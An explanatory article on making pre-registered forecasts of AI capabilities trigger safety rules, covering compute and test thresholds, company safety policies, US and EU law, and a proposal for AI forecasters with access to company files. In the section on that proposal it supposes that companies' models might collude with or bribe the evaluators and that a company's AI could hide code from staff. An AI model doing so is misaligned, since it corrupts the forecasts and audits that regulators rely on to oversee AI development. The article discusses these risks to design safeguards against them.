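# Pre-registered predictions of AI capabilities as triggers for AI policy

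## What it means to tie a rule to a prediction

Pre-registered predictions of AI capabilities are forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, fixed and dated before anyone can know the outcome. Some researchers and policy writers want these predictions to help decide when AI safety rules take effect. Most of those rules now depend on a model's size or on a test showing that it can do something dangerous.

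Take a single rule. A government wants AI companies to guard their models closely against people who would use them to make biological weapons. The safeguards are expensive and get in the way of ordinary users, so lawmakers do not want to impose them on every chatbot. They need a condition that says when the duty begins, and they could write it in three ways:

1. Safeguards are due for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
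2. Safeguards are due once a model has passed a set test: with its help, people who have no laboratory training complete a harmless task as hard as making a biological weapon.
3. Safeguards are due once a named panel of forecasters puts the chance that some model will pass that test within a year at 30% or more.

The panel and the 30% are placeholders. Each version contains a policy trigger, which is a condition in a rule that, when met, brings a duty, a restriction or a review into force. Version 1 has a compute trigger. Version 2 has an observed trigger, which fires when someone has shown that the capability exists. Version 3 has a forecast trigger, which fires when the predicted probability of a capability or a harm passes a set level.

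Version 3 needs the most elaborate procedure. The panel makes a capability prediction, which is a stated probability or range for what AI systems will be able to do by a given date or in a given model. To pre-register it, the panel records the number, the date, and the method of judging where nobody can alter them later. The method specifies which test counts, who runs it, how many participants have to succeed, and what happens if nobody runs it. When the year is up, someone applies those criteria to decide whether the event happened. This decision is called the resolution.

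Version 3 takes effect on the day the panel states its number, but the prediction may not resolve until a year later, after the companies have built and paid for the safeguards. If no model has passed the test by then, the panel was not necessarily wrong, since things with a 30% chance fail to happen seven times in ten. Version 3 still needs the test that triggers version 2, because that test resolves the prediction.

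### If-then commitments

Version 2 is an if-then commitment, a kind of promise or rule that companies and governments have discussed since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If an AI model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model.

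His worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make them. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person interactively so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has this ability, its developer must put two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and it must store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Restricting access is of little use without secure storage, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy of it.

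The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and see who managed to build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can run a version with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive, or quiz the model on biology, which is quick. Most tests in 2024 were the quick kind. A model that fails an easy quiz is probably far from the tripwire, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model has reached it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. The test in version 2 is one of his examples. If a model does well on it, he argues, there is no practical way to show that the model is safe, and developers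 should act as though it may well have the tripwire capability.

Much of the appeal of this design is that people can agree to it without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay only for some testing. An article in the AI policy publication Transformer praised if-then commitments for avoiding the dispute over whether and when the capability will arrive. A forecast trigger loses that advantage, because somebody has to give a numerical estimate of when, and companies incur costs based on that estimate.

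Still, the if-then framework also relies on forecasts. Karnofsky expects companies to plan from internal predictions of when a tripwire will be reached, so that they can staff their security teams in time. He also allows a "buffer", under which the safeguards are due when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before any model has clearly reached it. And one of his criteria for choosing a tripwire is that the capability might emerge relatively soon. The main difference from the prediction in version 3 is that nobody has to write these forecasts down as probabilities or check them afterwards.

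### Why compute is a weakening proxy, and why a test can come too late

The main practical advantage of compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that it costs little to calculate and that outsiders, such as the firms that supply the computing power, can verify it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. They recommend using compute as an initial filter, so that a model that crosses the threshold gets the regulator's attention and closer tests then determine which safeguards it needs. They say compute was mostly used this way in the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which had one of 10²⁶. Version 1 goes further than they recommend, because it bases the safeguards on compute alone.

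A compute trigger can miss capable models because engineers keep getting more out of the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ operations in its main run, a tenth of the limit in version 1, and later improvements have the effect of a 20-fold increase. The model then performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the limit. If the rule counts only the main run, as Heim and Koessler advise, the trigger does not fire.

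*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that a threshold on training compute may entirely miss the ability that reasoning models gain by doing more computing while they work on an answer. Caputo was writing in January 2025, amid disputed reports that ever larger training runs had begun to give disappointing results. His argument holds whether or not those reports were right, since it requires only that a good part of AI progress comes from something the threshold doesn't measure.

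A compute threshold is a kind of prediction. Whoever chose 10²⁶ operations was guessing the scale at which models would start to need oversight. They attached no probability to the guess, and nobody scores it for accuracy.

An observed trigger tracks the right thing, the capability itself, but it can fire late. In version 2, the duty to have safeguards begins only when a model passes the test, and by then the capability already exists and may have existed for some time. Karnofsky points out that a model that fails a test may succeed when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. Good tests with human participants also take a long time to run. The delay gets much longer if lawmakers wait for a tripwire to be crossed before they start on a law. The article in Transformer describes a scenario in which legislating takes 24 months after the crossing,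 and warns that this could be too late.

Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for risks whose safeguards are hard to build, because developers can adopt quick and cheap safeguards as soon as a risk looks plausible. This is sensible, but it means the tripwires in these commitments cover the risks that take longest to prepare for.

The promise to delay is supposed to cover the gap. A company that keeps the promise holds its model back until the safeguards are ready, and loses months because the warning came late. If a company breaks the promise, or never made it, the public is exposed to the model without those safeguards for the same months. More lead time, the time between a warning and the arrival of what it warns of, would have helped the company in the first case and the public in the second.

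### How far capabilities move while a safeguard is being built

The best-known measure of the pace of change is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, most of them in software, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs far less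 than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 2.5 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 5.7. A company that starts work when the best models have a horizon of 27 hours finishes when the horizon is roughly 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Under the slower trend that held from 2019 into 2025, with a doubling about every seven months, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in nine months. Over the 24 months of legislating, the current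 rate gives a factor of about 100, though few people would trust the trend that far ahead.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find when work on a safeguard must begin. If the safeguard has to be ready when models reach 160 hours, work must start when they reach 160 ÷ 5.7, or about 28 hours. A regulator could write that lower figure into the rule as a buffer. The trigger would then look purely observed, but it would still rest on a forecast. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the same buffer would give 17.5 months of warning instead of nine, and the company would start much earlier than it needed to. If growth sped up, the safeguard would be late.

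The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way would put the nine-month growth between about 4.8 and 6.9 times. It is less clear what a given horizon means in practice. METR (2026) cautions that a model's 50% horizon does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks to it, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. A measure based on software tasks also does not show when a model will pass a biology test. The example shows only how much a capability growing at this speed can change in nine months.

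Some forecasters already publish dated predictions about this curve. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By early March, she thought this prediction was much too conservative, because a model released in February had already measured at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the figure would be more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first prediction, but it comes from the new tasks. METR had warned in May that measurements from its old tasks were unreliable above 16 hours. Which of her two predictions looks better may therefore depend on which set of tasks counts. A full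 pre-registration would have specified in January which tasks counted and what to do if METR replaced them.

### Three roles for a prediction

A prediction can play three roles in a rule. In version 3 above, it triggers the rule. When the panel's forecast reaches 30%, the companies must provide the safeguards, even though nobody has yet seen a model with the capability. A rule like this has to specify whose forecast counts, how often the panel must update it, and whether the duty lapses if the forecast falls back to 20%.

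Alternatively, the prediction sets when a review happens. The law keeps version 2, so the safeguards still wait for a model to pass the test. But when the panel's forecast reaches 30%, the regulator has, say, 90 days to run the expensive laboratory study or reconsider whether the test and the compute limit still make sense. The companies' obligations don't change until the review is over, and the review may leave them unchanged.

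Finally, predictions can serve as evidence of how well the forecaster understands the technology. Before training each new model, a company predicts how the model will do on a list of tests. An independent party resolves and scores the predictions, and over the years the company builds a track record. No single number triggers any action. The regulator uses the record when it has to weigh a judgment it cannot check directly, such as a company's assurance that its next model will stay well short of the tripwire or that a given buffer is wide enough.

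In the first two roles, the prediction is used before the outcome is known, and it has to be about the danger the rule addresses. A prediction used as evidence is useful only after it resolves, and it can be about something harmless, such as a score on a coding test, as long as predicting that correctly reflects the same understanding. One prediction can serve in more than one role. For example, the panel's 30% forecast might trigger a review this year and count for or against the panel next year.

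## Company policies and laws in which expected capabilities already count

Several rules in force today take into account capabilities that nobody has yet seen. They all rely on a company's own expectations about its next models, not on a named panel and a number as in version 3. They differ in how precisely the company has to state those expectations and what it then has to do.

### Timeline estimates in the EU Code of Practice

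The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model above its compute threshold. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to make forecasts.

A company that signs must write a safety framework. For risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its models have not reached, and outlines the safeguards required at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties, and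 it may draw on surveys or forecasts produced with other companies.

This standard is loose because a company could write "between 2026 and 2030" without saying how confident it is that the date will fall in that range, and nobody could then score the answer.

These estimates go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. It gets access to the unredacted framework, and to each update, within five business days of the company confirming it. The public may see only a summary.

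Nobody has to score the estimates for accuracy. Companies promise their best efforts to collect information that bears on the estimates, and they review the whole framework at least once a year, but the review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The rule on safety margins comes closest to asking for a track record. A company must leave room for error when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and one example of what it should consider is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

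The AI Office could do the scoring itself, because every update to a framework carries a version number, a date and a list of changes. Two things would make this hard. When the Code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit. The Code's recitals also provide that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change", so a company whose predicted date proves wrong can cite that provision.

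A company that wants to do more than the minimum can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). For each risk, the template has blanks for the probability that the company will exceed its current highest tier within some number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until it does. The sample tier for cyberattacks is specific enough to check, because a model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company that enters 6, 14 and 30 months is predicting a 10% chance of reaching the tier within 6 months and a 10% chance of taking longer than 30. A regulator could learn little about the company's judgment from a single result, but with several years of such estimates it could check whether tiers were reached before the 10th percentile about one time in ten.

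The timeline estimate does not trigger anything by itself, but another clause does. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be, the company may not go ahead with the model until it has taken steps to keep the risks acceptable. It has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. A forecast can therefore trigger the clause, but the clause doesn't specify how likely an event must be to count as "reasonably foreseeable", or how many months "soon" covers. The timeline estimate could still help show that a risk was foreseeable, since a company whose own framework gives even odds of reaching the next tier within six months would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

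Expected capabilities also affect smaller duties. When a company decides which attackers its security must withstand, it has to consider its models' expected capabilities as well as their current ones. Its report on each model must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions may differ. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument for safety would fail. The company has to update the report if one of these conditions occurs, so in effect it writes some of its own if-then commitments.

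### Test results and expectations in company policies

The large AI companies also publish frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. Most of the thresholds concern what a model can do now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and during development too for a model with "Critical" capability. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The second criterion depends on observed progress, so it is met only months after the acceleration begins.

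In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each early-warning test, so that a model triggers the alert if it might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing. This is the buffer that Karnofsky described, and it depends on a forecast of how much the models will improve between tests.

Companies have also acted before test results were conclusive. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took a precautionary approach to biological weapons, putting the safeguards in place because they decided these models might have reached the threshold. OpenAI went further in December 2025 by applying an expectation to future models. It announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity, but attached no probability to this.

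### A threshold that Anthropic can meet by expecting to meet it

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026 has the clearest expectation clause. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one for automated research and development. Anthropic worries about automated research and development because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

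Either of two developments would meet the research threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five, or AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

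Doubling here means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together equal 9 times as much compute. Doubled progress would therefore mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

The policy adds two conditions. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or compute. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The second condition requires a prediction, so Anthropic could not apply it on observed progress alone. In July, the company clarified that it would not count a steady pace, even one far faster than its researchers could manage without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

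### The determination of November 10, 2026

Anthropic used its S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

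In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold. A day later, Cotra (2026) used METR's published findings to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have crossed it.

On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing again, this time to say it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had seen current models do. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold,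 though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing is about where the research is going.

There is a good case for letting an expectation count here, because a trigger based on observed progress would fire especially late. Much of the evidence on its pace is what the filing calls "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is finished.

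However, the determination is too vague to resolve as a prediction, so it can't add to a track record. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It gave no probability, and the policy doesn't define how likely something must be before the company "expects" it. More precise forecasts seem to exist. Zinner notes that Anthropic kept forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. Two days after the filing, he had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

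The policy sets out what Anthropic will do at this threshold:

- It will fund and complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
- It will systematically assess how its Claude models behave, partly by examining their internal workings.
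- It will get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses.
- It will publish risk reports on all of this, and at least one independent expert party will review them.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts the work at this threshold among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. None of these measures requires the company to slow down or hold back a model. Anthropic had also finished part of the work before the determination. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company's automated system for attacking its safeguards against biological weapons reached the bug bounty goal on October 6, ahead of a target date of January 1, 2027.

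That goal is more like a pre-registered prediction than the threshold decision is. In February, Anthropic published the target date, a method of judging success and a statement of "moderate confidence". But the goal concerned Anthropic's own work on safeguards, not what its models would be able to do, and Anthropic did not express its confidence as a number.

The policy does commit Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong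 argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Both commitments require predictions about other companies, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether the commitments to delay now apply. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, but in November the company decided that it had met the threshold without naming any model that had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". On November 18, the Future of Life Institute attacked the company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) for pursuing AI that can build itself.

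### How the commitments changed as the thresholds came closer

A few months earlier, the same determination might have stopped Anthropic's work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required the company to halt training once its AI passed a set threshold, and to continue only if it was sure the AI was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026.

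Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry. If one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore split its old commitments into a list of things it expects to do whatever happens and a more demanding list of recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. At the research threshold, those recommendations include a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, and controls on insiders, including the chief executive.

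This reasoning itself depends on a forecast. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful companies overtake it, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up a commitment meant to hold under pressure because it expected that pressure, and it published no probability for this forecast either.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 a matter of trust* reports that Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper had set out the case for if-then commitments, advocated for the new version. It adds that he now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake and prefers aspirational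 goals. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

A company that pauses alone might well achieve little if its competitors carry on. But an if-then commitment is useful because others can plan around it, and they can't if the company can rewrite it when the condition is about to be met.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. Its 2023 version called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold. In October 2024, it replaced this and other fixed requirements with general ones, including a requirement to make "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would improve its models. Nobody had to check these estimates. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how wide the buffer should be. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic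 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the dangers at that level did not warrant protection against such insiders.

At least one change, however, has added oversight. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has been able to demand an external review of any risk report.

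OpenAI's April 2025 revision also allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without action from regulators.

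### Laws that depend on size, revenue and incidents

The American laws passed so far do not fill this gap, because their requirements depend on the size of companies and models and on incidents that have already happened. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, adds annual independent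 audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | What brings the duties into force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training compute, revenue, incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue, incidents | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
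| Illinois SB 315 | Size of developer | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these triggers is a forecast, although SB 53 covers foreseeable risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk, but they don't have to predict when a future model will pose one.

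A company could still voluntarily bring a forecast under the law by putting an "expect" clause in its SB 53 framework, and California could then enforce that clause. Anthropic has avoided this, intentionally or not, by keeping the documents it uses to comply with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities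 grow. The power to limit growth comes closest to a forecast trigger, because the regulator would have to predict growth to keep it below a limit. If it waited to measure excessive growth, the more capable models would already exist.

Anthropic has asked for something similar. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building its successors. A confidential draft of the company's proposals to Congress, which Politico obtained in October, is narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same figures as in SB 53. To decide whether a model threatens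 that much harm, somebody has to predict what people will do with it.

Congress also directed the Defense Department, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee's tasks include analysing how advanced AI is likely to develop, up to systems that match or exceed humans at most kinds of thinking, and drafting policy on how the department should adopt and control these systems. It reports to the department's leaders and to Congress, and its forecasts impose no duties on AI companies.

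## Proposals to make predictions trigger regulation

None of the rules in force names a forecaster, sets a probability threshold, and specifies what happens when the forecast reaches it. The economist Jason Abaluck designed most of such a rule in June 2026, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. In his design, AI systems that read the companies' own files make the forecasts. Other proposals give predictions a smaller role. Some would have companies file their expectations before they train a model, and one would check whether a company can predict its model's results on tests the company has not run.

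### Abaluck's forecasters inside the companies

Under Abaluck's plan, a government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, on top of frontier models. Each evaluator has read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier company. Working separately, the evaluators estimate the probability of particular disasters, such as a biological catastrophe, within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. A dashboard shows how the estimated risk changes over time. If the risk gets too high, the company must stop developing frontier models.

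Each estimate assumes that the company continues with its current plans. During a pause, the evaluators estimate how likely the disaster would be if work resumed, and human auditors examine the company's safety. The pause ends once the estimate has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The estimate would fall much only if the company changed its plans or added safeguards, or if the rest of the world became better protected.

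Abaluck wants forecasts because tests of existing capabilities can come too late or measure a poor proxy for the danger. He wants AI to make the forecasts because it can update them constantly as new information comes in. AI can also cover more events than prediction markets, which need enough traders on every question.

The rule would require companies above a compute or capability threshold to keep auditable records, give the evaluators access, and get authorization for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeds a set level.

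The dashboard tracks several risks, so the rule needs a way to combine them. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of these risks. This is simple, but it understates the total risk. If three independent disasters have probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the headline figure is 4%, but the chance of at least one is 8.7%.

He writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, but he leaves other possible thresholds to separate analysis. He also concedes that a high forecast shows only that something must be done. To choose among remedies, a regulator would need forecasts of how much each one would lower the risk, and those depend heavily on the details of the remedy.

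Letting AI evaluators read everything could expose trade secrets. For example, an evaluator built on Claude that could read all of OpenAI's code might let Anthropic reconstruct it. Abaluck therefore proposes running the evaluators in secure environments with no outbound network connection. They would release only their probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator. Even the probabilities could be sensitive, since a sudden jump in one company's numbers would suggest to competitors that the company had discovered something.

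The companies' models might also persuade the evaluators to give misleading forecasts, for example by offering them something in return. To make this harder, Abaluck would use evaluators from different sources and hide their identities from the companies. Any sign of communication with an evaluator would trigger an alert and a harsh regulatory response.

A company that deliberately hid important information would face large civil penalties, loss of its permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges. Regular audits would check that the evaluators see everything. A company's AI could also hide code without anyone at the company knowing. Abaluck doubts that this can be entirely prevented and wants the evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts.

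Before any of this takes effect, the evaluators have to prove themselves on events that happen more often than disasters:

- They must beat public forecasts of such things as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and company valuations after a release.
- They must correctly forecast developments closer to the disasters, such as biosecurity failures that stop short of catastrophe, or success at persuading people to take costly actions.
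- On both kinds of question, they must do better than prediction markets or superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in past tournaments.

One of Abaluck's examples comes from Anthropic, which reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made the training code for a small neural network run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human made it run 4 times as fast. Researchers could repeat the exercise with larger networks and see whether the evaluators predict the speed-ups. Abaluck also provides a template for making each forecast as precise as a prediction-market contract.

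### Whether AI forecasters match the best people

When Abaluck published the plan, he thought proven human forecasters still beat the best models when both had similar information. He wanted regulators to add occasional forecasts from superforecasters until the models caught up. To show that models were improving, he reanalyzed results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast real events. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and adjusts it for question difficulty. Lower scores are better.

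Abaluck wanted to compare July 2024 with 2025–26, but no model had taken part throughout both periods. He linked them using six rounds that included both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which GPT-4.1 consistently scored 0.015 better. To avoid rewarding luck, he chose the best recent model for each round based on its earlier results. The newer models were more accurate, and a difference that large would appear only about 1.3% of the time if there had been no real improvement. He concluded that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but still not as well as superforecasters.

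This was out of date within weeks. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence that it was worse. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test can fail to detect a real difference.

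Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and it planned a new round for fall 2026.

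Superforecasters had expected parity to take longer. In a survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* stresses that many superforecasters thought an early win would mean little. One pointed out that if enough systems take the test, a system will eventually pass by chance.

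Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much forecasters improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably did better after the analysis allowed for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring 76.6 and 75.6 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better, compared with 70.9 for copying the price. The superforecasters also saw the price, so copying it cannot explain why Cassi drew level with them.

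Whether forecasters have a market price matters more for Abaluck's plan, because there will often be no public price for what one company's unreleased model might do. ForecastBench also tests simple models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it but only 51.5 without it, and answering "50%" every time would score 50. The better systems, though, can search for information, and Abaluck's evaluators would also have inside information. Where there is no public price, Abaluck suggests that companies could run internal markets and give employees money that they must use to trade.

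Newer comparisons come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that gives the same questions to its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 8.9 to 20 points per question. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on December 1 that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

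A team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing by 12.08 points. Abaluck wants a varied set of evaluators to make collusion harder, but a regulator that added weak ones for variety could lose a lot of accuracy.

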